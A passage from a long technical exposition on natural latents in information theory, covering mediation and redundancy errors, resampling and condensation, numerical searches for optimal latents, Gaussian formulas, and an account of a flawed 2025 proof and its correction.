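2. The first term can only grow if X2 joins Λ′, and I(X2,Λ′;X1|Λ) = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ). The first part of this sum is m. The second is at most r2, since X1 cannot supply more about Λ′ than X2 leaves unknown.

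The paper proves the same result with graphs. It starts from a graph in which Λ points to X1 and X2, attaches a copy of Λ′ to each, and adds up the errors.

No smaller bound holds in general. An example is the two coins that agree 90% of the time. If Λ is X2 and Λ′ is X1, then m = 0, r1 = 0 and r2 = 0.469 bits, and the uncertainty about X1 given X2 is exactly 0.469 bits.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it in either role. Any other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines any other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents therefore determine each other, up to the errors.

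Alice's guarantee follows because Bob's latent is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use X1 or X2 itself as his latent, since conditioning on either one makes the pair independent. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. The converse assumes that Alice's latent mediates. A commenter on the online version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper points out that without this assumption a constant would also qualify, because it is a function of everything.

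### How small the errors can be

An exact natural latent exists for two observables only if they are independent given their common part in Gács and Körner's sense. If Alice's and Bob's drawings contain the same green lines, and each adds purple lines at random, the green lines are an exact natural latent. The two coins have no exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (June 2026) adds that even a noisy latent with zero stochastic redundancy errors can carry no more information about the observables than this common part.

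Most interesting cases are therefore approximate. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Her prior over the bias is uniform from 0 to 1. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so m = 0. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority on average. The theorem bounds the uncertainty that remains about the first majority given the bias at 0.058 bits, or 0.12 if one uses the larger redundancy error for both batches. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

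The majority is redundant but not natural, because it leaves most of the dependence between the batches unexplained. The bias explains that dependence but is not fully redundant. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) calculates the bias's stochastic redundancy error when Alice and Bob each see a separate run of the same length. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate, so the error is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Longer runs do not reduce it. For a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities, the same argument gives 2.5 bits.

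Whether half a bit is small depends on how much the latent carries. Two runs of 500 flips together carry about 4.4 bits about a coin's bias. The same reasoning gives half a bit for the two halves of the box of gas, but a litre of gas fixes its temperature to about one part in 10¹¹, or roughly 35 bits, so temperature comes much closer to the ideal.

The earlier formula for the stochastic redundancy errors of exact mediators extends to every latent over two observables:

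I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(X;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

A latent's redundancy error increases with every bit it carries beyond what the observables share, and with every shared bit it fails to explain. For normal variables, the same post uses Sula and Gastpar's solution of the relaxed Wyner problem to find the best trade-off between mediation and redundancy error. With a correlation of 0.8 and zero mediation error, each redundancy error is at least 0.424 bits. Allowing 0.05 bits of mediation error lowers this minimum to 0.258 bits.

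The larger of the two kinds of error can be reduced to 0.159 bits but no further, whatever form the latent takes. This minimum rises to 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1. At exactly 1 it drops to zero, because either variable is then a natural latent.

### Strong and weak redundancy

Everything so far uses strong redundancy, where any single observable nearly determines the latent. In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell asked only for **weak redundancy**, where any set of all the observables but one does so. The difference is large for 1,000 flips of a biased coin, with the bias as the latent:

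| Condition | Stochastic redundancy error, bits |
|---|---|
| Strong, each flip an observable | 4.1 |
| Strong, two halves of 500 flips | 0.5 |
| Weak, each flip an observable | 0.0007 |

A mediator still determines every weakly redundant latent. In the exact case, once Λ is known, one can change the observables one at a time to any other values possible given Λ. Each change leaves Λ′ the same because the other observables determine it, so Λ′ has only one possible value given Λ. When the conditions hold only approximately, each change can add error, so the error bound grows with the number of observables. This is why Wentworth and Lorell now usually group the observables into a few blocks and require strong redundancy.

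Weak redundancy also allows latents that summarize nothing. In the XOR triple, any two coins determine the third, so a latent that copies all three has zero weak redundancy error and zero mediation error, although it fails strong redundancy.

The noise in a latent can matter as much as the choice between strong and weak redundancy. Replacing the coin's bias with the exact number of heads in the 1,000 flips raises the mediation error from zero to nearly 5 bits and the weak redundancy error from 0.0007 to about 0.72, even though the two latents seem almost the same. The last digits of the count record details of individual flips, so given the count, 999 flips determine the last one. Drawing a value at random from the probability distribution of the bias given the flips adds noise that erases those digits.

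Noisy latents have a weaker guarantee. Two of them need not determine each other, since each can contain its own random digits, but they approximately agree on what they reveal about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell based their 2025 paper on deterministic redundancy to avoid this limitation. Whether a good noisy latent always implies a good deterministic one is an open problem.

### Building a natural latent by resampling

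The theorems test a candidate latent but do not say where to find one. One method starts from P(X) alone. For each observable, draw a new value from its distribution given all the others, and let the latent be the collection of new values:

P(X′=x′|X=x) = Π P(Xi = x′i | the other observables in x)

Suppose a die is rolled 500 times in each of three runs. To resample run 1, one would estimate the die's bias from runs 2 and 3, draw a bias from the resulting distribution, and simulate 500 new rolls. Runs 2 and 3 are resampled the same way. If a natural latent exists, each observable is roughly that latent plus its own noise. Resampling replaces the noise but keeps the latent, because the other observables determine it.

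For this latent, low strong redundancy error is enough to ensure low mediation error. By construction, the new value X′j is related to the other observables exactly as Xj was, so it predicts them equally well. If X′ adds little to the prediction once Xj is known, then Xj also adds little once X′ is known. The mediation error between Xj and the rest is therefore at most the redundancy error for Xj.

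The second guarantee compares X′ with the best alternative. If any latent over three or more observables has mediation error m and strong stochastic redundancy error r, then the strong redundancy error of X′ is at most

9m + 7r

The proof first shows that each observable nearly mediates between any two others, so X′ is weakly redundant. The unknown natural latent therefore nearly mediates between X′ and the data. Any one observable approximately determines that latent, and therefore X′ as well.

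The argument does not cover two observables, but we can still apply the construction to the two coins. The new X1 is X2 with a 10% chance of flipping, and the new X2 is X1 with the same chance. The result has a mediation error of 0.090 bits and a redundancy error of 0.211 bits for each coin. The hidden fair coin has lower errors, at 0 and 0.171 bits. For the XOR triple, any two coins determine the third, so resampling changes nothing and the resulting latent is a full copy of the three coins.

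Wentworth and Lorell checked the construction on 24 noisy measurements of a standard normal quantity θ, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. They computed X′ from the distribution of the measurements and compared it with θ, the latent they had used to generate them:

| Error, bits | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 (to rounding) | 0.001046 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.138992 | 2.130707 |
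| Weak redundancy | 0.030377 | 0.030057 |

X′ does nearly as well as θ on mediation and slightly better on redundancy. Both are poor natural latents under the strong condition, because one measurement gives only 1.16 of the 3.30 bits that all 24 give about θ. Grouping the measurements into two blocks of 12 would reduce the error for θ to 0.49 bits.

The guaranteed bound on the error of X′ was 7 × 2.139, or about 15 bits, which is very loose here. The guarantee also implies that no latent for this system has 9m + 7r below 2.13 bits. With zero mediation error, for example, the redundancy error must be at least 0.30 bits. The construction's main use is to rule out better latents in this way. A researcher who only wants a good latent can also search for one numerically by minimizing the two errors.

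### Agents who almost agree

Alice's guarantee assumes that she and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) gives a counterexample to the natural extension of this guarantee to nearly equal predictions. A channel takes in a million random bits, X1, and outputs a million bits, X2. Either the channel works and X2 = X1, or it is broken and X1 and X2 are independent. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

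The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. A copy of X1 is almost exactly natural for Alice, and a constant is almost exactly natural for Bob. The errors are at most about 2⁻³⁰ bits, but the copy carries a million bits and the constant carries none. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, both latents can come arbitrarily close to natural while the gap between them grows exponentially relative to the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

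One reply is that 50 bits is a large disagreement. Alice is almost certain that the output will match the input, while Bob gives this a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. A single matching transmission would convince Bob that the channel works, and their predictions for the next one would then agree. The post itself suggests KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness, but Wentworth wants to keep it because it fits the mathematics of thermodynamics.

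Some commenters doubt that robustness is desirable here. One points out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists think about the whole brain, so a small amount of evidence can rightly replace one set of concepts with another. Another suggests that realistic agents would keep a separate latent and probability for each hypothesis, instead of one latent for the mixture.

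The resampling construction offers a more technical solution. It gives Alice a latent that nearly always contains the message and Bob one that is nearly always noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits of information, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what each value of the latent implies for the data. In July 2024 Wentworth added a proof that resampled latents have a similar guarantee for any two distributions, although the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

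A later post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, gives a theorem that a latent that is robustly natural for a mixture is also natural for each of its components. The post is motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

### A dog has no dog atoms

The other main objection is that an everyday concept like "dog" fails strong redundancy over atoms, because one cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. The theory's developers accept this, and they also find weak redundancy too easy to satisfy, since one can remove far more than one atom and still recognize the dog.

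Changing the observables solves part of the problem. For a single dog, they can be its face, bark and genome, each of which identifies it as a dog. For the general properties of dogs, they can be large random groups of dogs, so that a three-legged dog has little effect. For a machine whose parts reveal its state only in combination, they can be the whole machine at different times. In each case, the latent depends on how someone divided the world into observables. The theory takes that division as given, and Alice and Bob must already agree on it.

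The developers have also considered a condition between strong and weak redundancy, under which most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms would be enough to determine the latent. The simplest version fails for codes that spread a message over many parts so that any 2% of them reveal it but smaller sets reveal nothing. The developers suspected that such codes need parts with enormous entropy, so a limit on entropy would exclude them. This looks doubtful, because Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme works with a thousand parts of about ten bits each.

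### Condensation: a latent for every group of observables

A single natural latent can also fail because different pairs of observables share different things. In the earlier example of three people who each hold a different two of three coins, a latent that makes them independent must record all three coins. Each person lacks one, so the strong redundancy error is 1 bit.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of **condensation** (2025) handles this case by allowing a separate latent for each group of observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (March 2026) explains the scoring. Each observable must be recoverable from the latents that contribute to it. The score of a set of observables is the sum of the entropies of all latents that contribute to any of them, each conditional on the latents above it. The latents above a given latent are those that contribute to all the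 same observables and at least one other. The score is never below the joint entropy of the set, and a perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every set at once.

*Condensation and relevance* compares the links between latents and observables to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find the books they need for a given question. In this analogy, the score is the amount of reading. Storing everything in one latent is efficient for someone who needs all the observables, but someone who needs only one has to read more than necessary.

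In the three-person example, each shared coin becomes the latent for the pair that holds it. One person's score is 2 bits, and the score for any two or all three is 3 bits. These scores equal the joint entropies, so the condensation is perfect even though no good strong natural latent exists.

For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, there is one shared latent, and each coin also has a private latent that supplies whatever the shared one leaves out. The table gives the excess of the score over its minimum:

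| Shared latent (excess in bits) | X1 | X2 | Both coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Full copy | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| "Both heads" | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.007 |
| Hidden fair coin | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.127 |

The excess for a single coin is the deterministic redundancy error, H(Λ|Xi). The excess for both coins together is the mediation error plus the latent's noise, H(Λ|X). Condensation therefore penalizes the hidden coin for its randomness, and "both heads" does better in every column. Under stochastic redundancy, however, the hidden coin has the lower errors.

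The summary proves that a natural latent with errors of at most ε gives a condensation with an excess of at most 2ε. Conversely, collecting all the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one observable gives an approximate weak natural latent. In the example of the three people, this collection is all three coins, which any two people know between them. The collected latents also form a strong natural latent if the observables share almost nothing beyond what is common to all of them.

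Condensation also has an agreement theorem. For any group of observables, consider the collection containing the group's latent and all the latents above it. Any two perfect condensations have collections that determine each other. Individual latents need not match exactly, because a lower latent may repeat information from a higher one. The uniqueness of exact natural latents is the special case where the only shared latent is the one at the top.

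In a longer example, the data are 36 points in the plane, drawn from four clusters that have the same shape and form two groups. A model that predicts each point from the previous ones scores perfectly on the whole data set but very badly on the last point alone, because every earlier variable contributes to it. A neural network that generates all the points from one random vector scores very badly on every small set. A model with separate latents for the shape, the group centres and the cluster centres scores well on most sets.

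Even that model is not perfect, because one point locates its cluster's centre only approximately. Perfect condensation requires any single observable to determine every latent that contributes to it, so it is strict in the same way as strong redundancy. Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect scores, where information may leak into neighbouring latents. One then has to combine the latents of several nearby groups in one model to approximately recover the information in a single group's latent in the other.

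## Optimizing mediation and redundancy error directly

For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, the resampled latent has a total error of 0.512 bits, counting the mediation error and one stochastic redundancy error for each coin. The hidden fair coin has 0.342 bits. Neither is the best latent for these coins. To find the best one, we can treat the errors as a loss and minimize it over P(Λ|X):

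loss = w × TC(X|Λ) + Σ I(Λ; the rest|Xi)

where w is the weight on mediation error. Wentworth and Lorell used a weighted sum of this kind in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post (the symbol ∃ means "there exists") whose proof later turned out to contain an invalid step. Their reason was that if no error of a latent can fall without another rising, then that latent minimizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

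Each redundancy error equals I(X;Λ) − I(Xi;Λ), and the identity for the drop in total correlation gives the mediation error. Substituting both turns the loss into

**loss = w TC(X) + (n + w) I(X;Λ) − (1 + w) Σ I(Xi;Λ)**

Suppose k of the n observables contain a copy of the same fair bit. Recording the bit adds n + w to the loss and subtracts (1 + w) × k, so it lowers the loss only if k is greater than (n + w)/(1 + w). With 1,000 observables, at least 501 must contain the bit if w = 1, but only 11 if w = 99. The weight w therefore determines how widely a feature must be shared before the search records it.

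For two observables, the loss is the one Huang and El Gamal's bipartite solver minimizes, with their β equal to 1 + w. Their update formula applies with exponent κ = (1 + w)/(n + w). As w grows, κ approaches 1 and the update approaches CorEx's.

### The best latent for the two coins

Let Λ be a two-valued latent that follows the coins with probability l when they agree and is a fair toss when they differ. Given one coin, Λ matches it with probability q = 0.9l + 0.05. Writing h for the entropy of a two-valued variable, as before, the errors are

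- mediation: 2h(q) − 0.9h(l) − 0.569
- redundancy, for each coin: h(q) − 0.9h(l) − 0.1

| l | Mediation error, bits | Redundancy error per coin, bits | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unrelated to the coins) | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.337 | 0.028 | 0.394 |
| 0.9 | 0.177 | 0.062 | 0.302 |
| 0.957 | 0.064 | 0.102 | 0.269 |
| 0.997 (hidden fair coin) | 0 | 0.171 | 0.342 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.186 | 0.377 |

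With w = 1, the minimum is at l = 0.957. This latent leaves 0.064 bits of dependence that the hidden coin would remove, but it lowers the two redundancy errors by 0.138 bits in total.

A latent that is a deterministic function of the coins has a total error of at least 0.469 bits, which a copy of X1 achieves. Adding a little noise to the copy lowers the total. If Λ differs from X1 in a random 1% of cases, the mediation error rises from 0 to 0.025 bits, but the information X1 adds about Λ once X2 is known falls from 0.469 to 0.413 bits, for a total of 0.438 bits.

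### Why the search can get stuck

If the loss were convex in P(Λ|X), any local minimum would be a global one. Gillen and Harwood's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) shows that redundancy error is convex by writing it as the KL divergence between two distributions that both change linearly with P(Λ|X). The argument fails for mediation error because the factored distribution P(Λ)P(X1|Λ)P(X2|Λ) does not change linearly with P(Λ|X).

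The latent with l = 1 is the average of a copy of X1 and a copy of X2, which was mentioned earlier in connection with Wyner's common information. Its redundancy error is 0.186 bits per coin, compared with an average of 0.234 for the two copies. Its mediation error is 0.004, while both copies have zero.

Larger observables allow local minima that are far from the best solution, and each additional shared feature adds more of them. Suppose that each of two observables is a pair of coins, A and B. The two A coins disagree 10% of the time, the two B coins disagree 5% of the time, and A and B are independent. A two-valued latent can track only one kind of coin well. The best latent that tracks A has a total error of 0.982 bits, of which 0.714 bits come from the dependence between the B coins, while the best latent that tracks B has a total error of 0.729 bits. Small changes to the first latent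 cannot improve it, so a local search that starts near it never finds the second.

If the latent must be a function of the observables, the search is discrete, because each latent is a way of grouping the possible outcomes. There are 15 ways to group the four outcomes of two coins, 21,147 for two three-valued observables, and more than ten billion for two four-valued observables.

### Gillen and Harwood's experiments

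Gillen and Harwood wanted to know how much worse the best deterministic latent can be than the best noisy one. For each joint distribution of two observables, they searched numerically for the latent with the lowest total error under each kind of redundancy error and compared the two totals.

They started with two fair coins and a two-valued latent. Each matching outcome had probability ¼ + δ and each mixed outcome had probability ¼ − δ, so the coins disagreed with probability ½ − 2δ. Our example has δ = 0.2. For δ below 1/8, where the coins disagree more than a quarter of the time, the best noisy latent was a constant. Above 1/8, the best latent had the form used in the table, where it is set by a fair toss whenever the coins differ.

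The switch at 1/8 follows from the formulas. At l = ½, the second derivative of the total error is positive when the coins disagree more than 25% of the time and negative when they disagree less. Below 25%, setting the first derivative to zero gives

l/(1 − l) = [q/(1 − q)]^(4/3)

Gillen and Harwood used Mathematica to express the solution as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They also checked that no small change to the latent lowers its error. They think the solution is the global minimum but have not proved it.

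The best deterministic latent also switches, from a copy to a constant. Harwood had already reported this from an earlier run in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. For fair coins, the switch happens at 11% disagreement, where the copy and the constant each have a total error of 0.5 bits and the best noisy latent has 0.275. The ratio of these errors, 1.82, is the largest in the sweep. In our example, with 10% disagreement, it is 1.75. Biased coins changed the curves but did not seem to raise the largest ratio.

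For two three-valued observables, Gillen and Harwood ran one search inside another. The outer search used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial from the results so far, to look for joint distributions with a large ratio. The inner search looked for the best latent of each kind. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79, except for a few higher ones where the inner search had stopped at a poor local minimum. They report many local optima, a problem that gets much worse as the observables take more values.

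They treat these results as moderately strong evidence that the ratio is always small. The evidence from the larger search is weaker than it looks, because a three-valued variable whose third value never occurs is a two-valued variable, so the search should have reached a ratio of at least 1.82. Errors in the inner search can also hide a large ratio. If the inner search misses the best noisy latent, the ratio comes out too low and gives no reason to check it, whereas missing the best deterministic latent makes the ratio too high, which attracts attention.

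Later results confirm that the searches missed worse cases. In August 2026, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* said that the value 1.838 kept appearing in numerical tests, and a commenter then reported a case with a ratio of at least 1.948.

Wentworth and Lorell also optimized latents numerically. In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they say the results often lacked the structure their proof assumed. They noticed the structure in some results only once they knew what to look for.

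### Normal variables, where a formula replaces the search

*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* attributes much of the difficulty in proving theorems about natural latents to the lack of general formulas. Such formulas do exist when the observables are normally distributed. For a single pair of these observables, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* checks the formula with a random search over valid latents, none of which did better.

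If the observables are vectors, canonical correlation analysis splits them into independent pairs. The best latent reduces every correlation above a certain level to that level and leaves weaker ones unchanged. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* calls this level the waterline. For the loss above, the waterline is 1/(1 + w) by Sula and Gastpar's formula.

With w = 1, the waterline is 0.5. If students' reading and arithmetic scores have canonical correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, the best latent reduces the first to 0.5 and contains no information about the second. With w = 3, the waterline is 0.25, so the latent contains information about both. The two coins have the same waterline as a normal pair. With w = 1, a constant latent is best when their correlation is below 0.5, which means they disagree more than 25% of the time.

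### Fixing the entropy of the latent

In *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, Daniel C proposes a simpler objective, which is to maximize Σ I(Xi;Λ) while holding the entropy of the latent Λ fixed. He claims that this minimizes mediation and redundancy error at the same time, and that the objective is probably easier to compute than the errors.

For the deterministic errors, which sum to n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ), the claim about redundancy is correct whether or not the latent contains noise.

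The mediation error is TC(X) − Σ I(Xi;Λ) + I(X;Λ), and fixing the entropy does not fix the last term. If Λ is a function of X, then I(X;Λ) = H(Λ), and maximizing the sum does minimize the mediation error. A noisy latent carries less information about X than its entropy, by an amount that varies from one latent to another. Three latents over the two coins, all with an entropy of 1 bit, show what can go wrong:

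| Latent | Σ I(Xi;Λ), bits | I(X;Λ), bits | Mediation error, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X1 | 1.531 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the coins if they agree, otherwise a fair toss | 1.427 | 0.900 | 0.004 |
| Hidden fair coin | 1.404 | 0.873 | 0 |

The middle latent has a larger sum than the hidden coin but also a larger mediation error. The proof in the post restricts the latent to functions of X at this step, but the claim at the top omits the restriction.

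With the restriction, the objective is the same as CorEx's. CorEx maximizes Σ I(Xi;Λ) − I(X;Λ), and I(X;Λ) now equals the latent's fixed entropy. The proposal therefore amounts to CorEx with a limit on the latent's entropy instead of its number of values.

Daniel C also describes how the errors change as the allowed entropy grows from zero, where the latent is a constant. The best latent's mediation error falls and its redundancy error rises. A follow-up post, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, divides this curve into three stretches:

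- Up to the largest entropy that a latent can have with zero redundancy error, which is Gács and Körner's common information, adding entropy lowers the mediation error at no cost.
- Above the smallest entropy of a latent with zero mediation error, adding entropy only adds redundancy error.
- Between these two points, lowering one error raises the other.

An exact natural latent exists when the two points coincide. In the earlier example of X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C), both are at 1 bit. For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, Gács and Körner's quantity is zero, and the smallest exact mediator that is a function of the coins is a copy of one of them, which has 1 bit. The whole range from 0 to 1 bit is therefore a trade-off between mediation and redundancy error.

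In small examples, the curve consists of a few separate points. The 15 groupings of the coins' outcomes have only nine different entropies. Three of these, between 0.28 and 0.57 bits, belong to latents that leave more dependence than a constant does. The useful latents are the constant, "both heads" at 0.993 bits and the copy at 1 bit. No function of the coins has an entropy of exactly half a bit, and adding noise to reach that entropy breaks the argument about mediation. The limit should therefore be an upper bound on the entropy, not a required value.

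### Testing candidates found by other means

The theory's developers mostly expect people to find candidate latents by some other method, such as clustering or inspecting a neural network's internal signals, and then check the errors. This avoids the search, but the candidate's errors need a baseline. Gillen and Harwood point out that, for two observables, a constant and a copy of either observable are always available as latents, so a useful candidate must have a lower total error than all three.

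The trivial score can be far from the best possible. A commenter on the post describes two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. All three trivial latents have an error of k bits, but using the shared bits as the latent gives zero error.

In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest a test for data sets that needs no separate latent. One looks for three measured variables, each of which mediates between the other two. For variables A, B and C, this means that

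I(A;B|C), I(B;C|A) and I(A;C|B)

are all small. If C is treated as a latent over A and B, the first quantity is its mediation error and the other two are its redundancy errors. By symmetry, each of the three variables is a natural latent over the other two.

A commenter illustrates this with the temperature of a bathroom, whether the mirror is fogged and whether one has goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are independent. Another commenter notes that the example works only if the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that cause goose pimples. Once a triple is found, Wentworth and Lorell plan to compute what all three variables determine. Here, that would be whether the temperature is on the cold side of the shared threshold.

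The test works well on the three coins that each copy a hidden coin with a 5.28% error rate. Each of the three quantities is 0.090 bits. As a latent for the first two coins, the third coin has a total error of 0.271 bits, close to the best latent's 0.269 and lower than that of the hidden coin that produced all three. For three normal variables with pairwise correlations of 0.8, each quantity is 0.159 bits. As explained in the previous section, no latent over two such variables can bring the larger of its two kinds of error below that value.

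Low values alone are not enough, because three unrelated variables pass the test perfectly with no dependence to explain. The dependence between A and B must also be large before conditioning on C. Three columns that record the same measurement in different units also pass. The test can miss a latent that many variables reflect weakly, such as the bias of a coin, unless the flips are first grouped into blocks. The number of triples also grows quickly, reaching about 167 billion for a data set with 10,000 variables.

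### Neural networks and real data

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that minimizes mediation and redundancy error together for a neural network's representations or a real data set. The known results come from small probability tables and formulas for normal variables. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests a test on neural networks but does not run it. If shared concepts follow the waterline, they should lose whole features one at a time as two observers' views overlap less, rather than blurring gradually.

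The loss contains the same information terms as residual dependence, with the same signs, so one could train a network to minimize it using the combination of lower and upper bounds described earlier. The result may still be a local minimum.

Some existing models already come close to this. With an ideal decoder that treats pixels separately and an ideal prior, the loss of a β-VAE equals the one above, up to a constant and a change of scale, if

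β = (n + w)/(1 + w)

For a 64 × 64 pixel image, β = 4 corresponds to a weight of 1,364 on mediation error. Weighting mediation and redundancy error equally would require β to be about 2,049, and the latent would then record only information that more than half of the pixels each reveal. The β-VAE experiments described earlier scored latents by how well they matched known factors such as shape and position, so they do not show how low either error was.

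## Whether a deterministic latent always comes close to the best noisy one

The best latent for the two coins that agree 90% of the time is noisy and has a total error of 0.269 bits. The best function of the coins, a copy of one of them, has a total error of 0.469 bits. If the best function always came close to the best noisy latent, a search could ignore noisy latents and, for these coins, choose among the 15 ways to group their outcomes instead of infinitely many distributions P(Λ|X).

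Theorists have a second reason to prefer deterministic latents, which is that they simplify proofs. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves the main results about natural latents in a few lines by requiring low H(Λ|Xi). An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper allowed noise, and nearly every theorem in it needed the assumption that Alice's and Bob's latents are independent given the data. Latents that are functions of the data meet this assumption automatically.

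In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a latent has a mediation error and two stochastic redundancy errors of at most ε each, then there is also a latent whose mediation error and two deterministic redundancy errors are each at most about ε. They would accept a bound 2 or 3 times larger.

### When the errors are exactly zero

The exact case has a short proof. If both stochastic redundancy errors are zero, then P(Λ|x1,x2) = P(Λ|x1) = P(Λ|x2) for every pair of values that can occur. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a May 2025 post about a related question, turns this into a graph with one node for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and a link between any two values that can occur together. All values connected by a chain of links give Λ the same distribution.

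The graph therefore splits into separate pieces, and Λ depends on the data only through the piece they fall in. Anything else in Λ is noise. The label of the piece is a function of either observable, and if Λ removes all the dependence, so does the label. Here is a joint distribution with two pieces:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
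| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Within each block the observables are independent, so the block label accounts for all 0.971 bits that they share.

This label is the common part in Gács and Körner's sense. Moving a probability of 0.0001 into one of the zero cells joins the two pieces and makes the label a constant, as it already is for the two coins. A proof of the approximate case therefore cannot rely on which outcomes are possible.

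### Rounding a measurement

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the temperature varies over a much wider range. By the formulas for normal variables, the best noisy latent has three errors of about 0.21 bits each, one for mediation and two for redundancy, which total 0.62 bits.

The obvious function is the first reading, rounded. The first thermometer then determines the latent exactly, and the errors are:

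| Rounded to the nearest | H(Λ\|X2), bits | Mediation error, bits | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 degrees | 1.39 | 0.17 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| 1 degree | 0.37 | 1.14 | 1.51 |

If the steps are fine, the second thermometer's reading often falls on the other side of a boundary from the first, and if they are coarse, the readings still predict each other within a step. The best step is about 0.5 degrees, which gives twice the error of the noisy latent, though some other function of the two readings might do better.

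### The proof of August 2025 and its flaw

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It had three steps:

1. Resample the latent by drawing a new value from P(Λ|X1). X2 then adds nothing about the new latent once X1 is known, so one redundancy error is exactly zero.
2. Among latents at least as good as this one on all three errors, take one where no error can fall without another rising. The derivatives of a weighted sum of the errors must vanish there. With one redundancy error at zero, this forces any two latent values that can occur with the same value of X1 to give the same distribution for X1.
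3. Merge the latent values that give the same distribution. No error increases, and X1 now determines the merged latent.

The first step relied on their earlier post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed that resampling multiplies the redundancy error by at most 9. The proof first replaced the latent with a blank most of the time. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it seemed enough to consider tiny errors. For two nearly equal distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is about twice the squared distance between the vectors √P and √Q. The proof connected the two distributions of interest by three steps of length at most √ε each, which gives a distance of at most 3√ε and a squared distance at most 9ε.

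In October 2025, Gillen and Harwood found that the approximation in the proof fails. It requires the ratio of P to Q to be close to 1 for every outcome, but inserting blanks makes the outcomes rarer without changing their ratios. If P makes a rare outcome ten times as probable as Q does, the true divergence is 1.5 times the approximate one, however rare the outcome. If P makes it a million times as probable, the true divergence is 6.4 times as large.

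Their first counterexample had a redundancy error more than ten times the larger of the two original errors, and they later found cases where the ratio grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical tests but attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen spent a day looking for a bug in his code before he trusted the result, and the pair confirmed it with high-precision arithmetic.

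Wentworth and Lorell first considered changing the measure of error. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) showed that the resampling step works with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average KL divergence from two distributions to their midpoint, so it never exceeds 1 bit, and a rare outcome with an extreme probability ratio adds little to it. For the same reason, a small Jensen–Shannon divergence does not guarantee a small KL divergence, so the result does not restore the original theorem.

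They also proved a weaker result for KL divergence, which they called the chainability of redunds. They replaced P(Λ|X1,X2) with P(Λ|X1), then averaged over the values of X1 that are likely given X2. The KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is at most the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors. For the hidden fair coin, the divergence is 0.231 bits and the sum is 0.342 bits. But the failed step needed a bound on the errors of the resampled latent, and this result bounds only how far the original distribution is from the new one. They could not repair the proof.

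Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the conjecture another way. One can often write a noisy latent as a random mixture of functions, so they looked for a lower bound on the mixture's error in terms of the functions' errors. But convexity gives only an upper bound on the redundancy error, and the reverse inequalities they tried gave ratios that diverge in some limit.

### The machine-checked theorem

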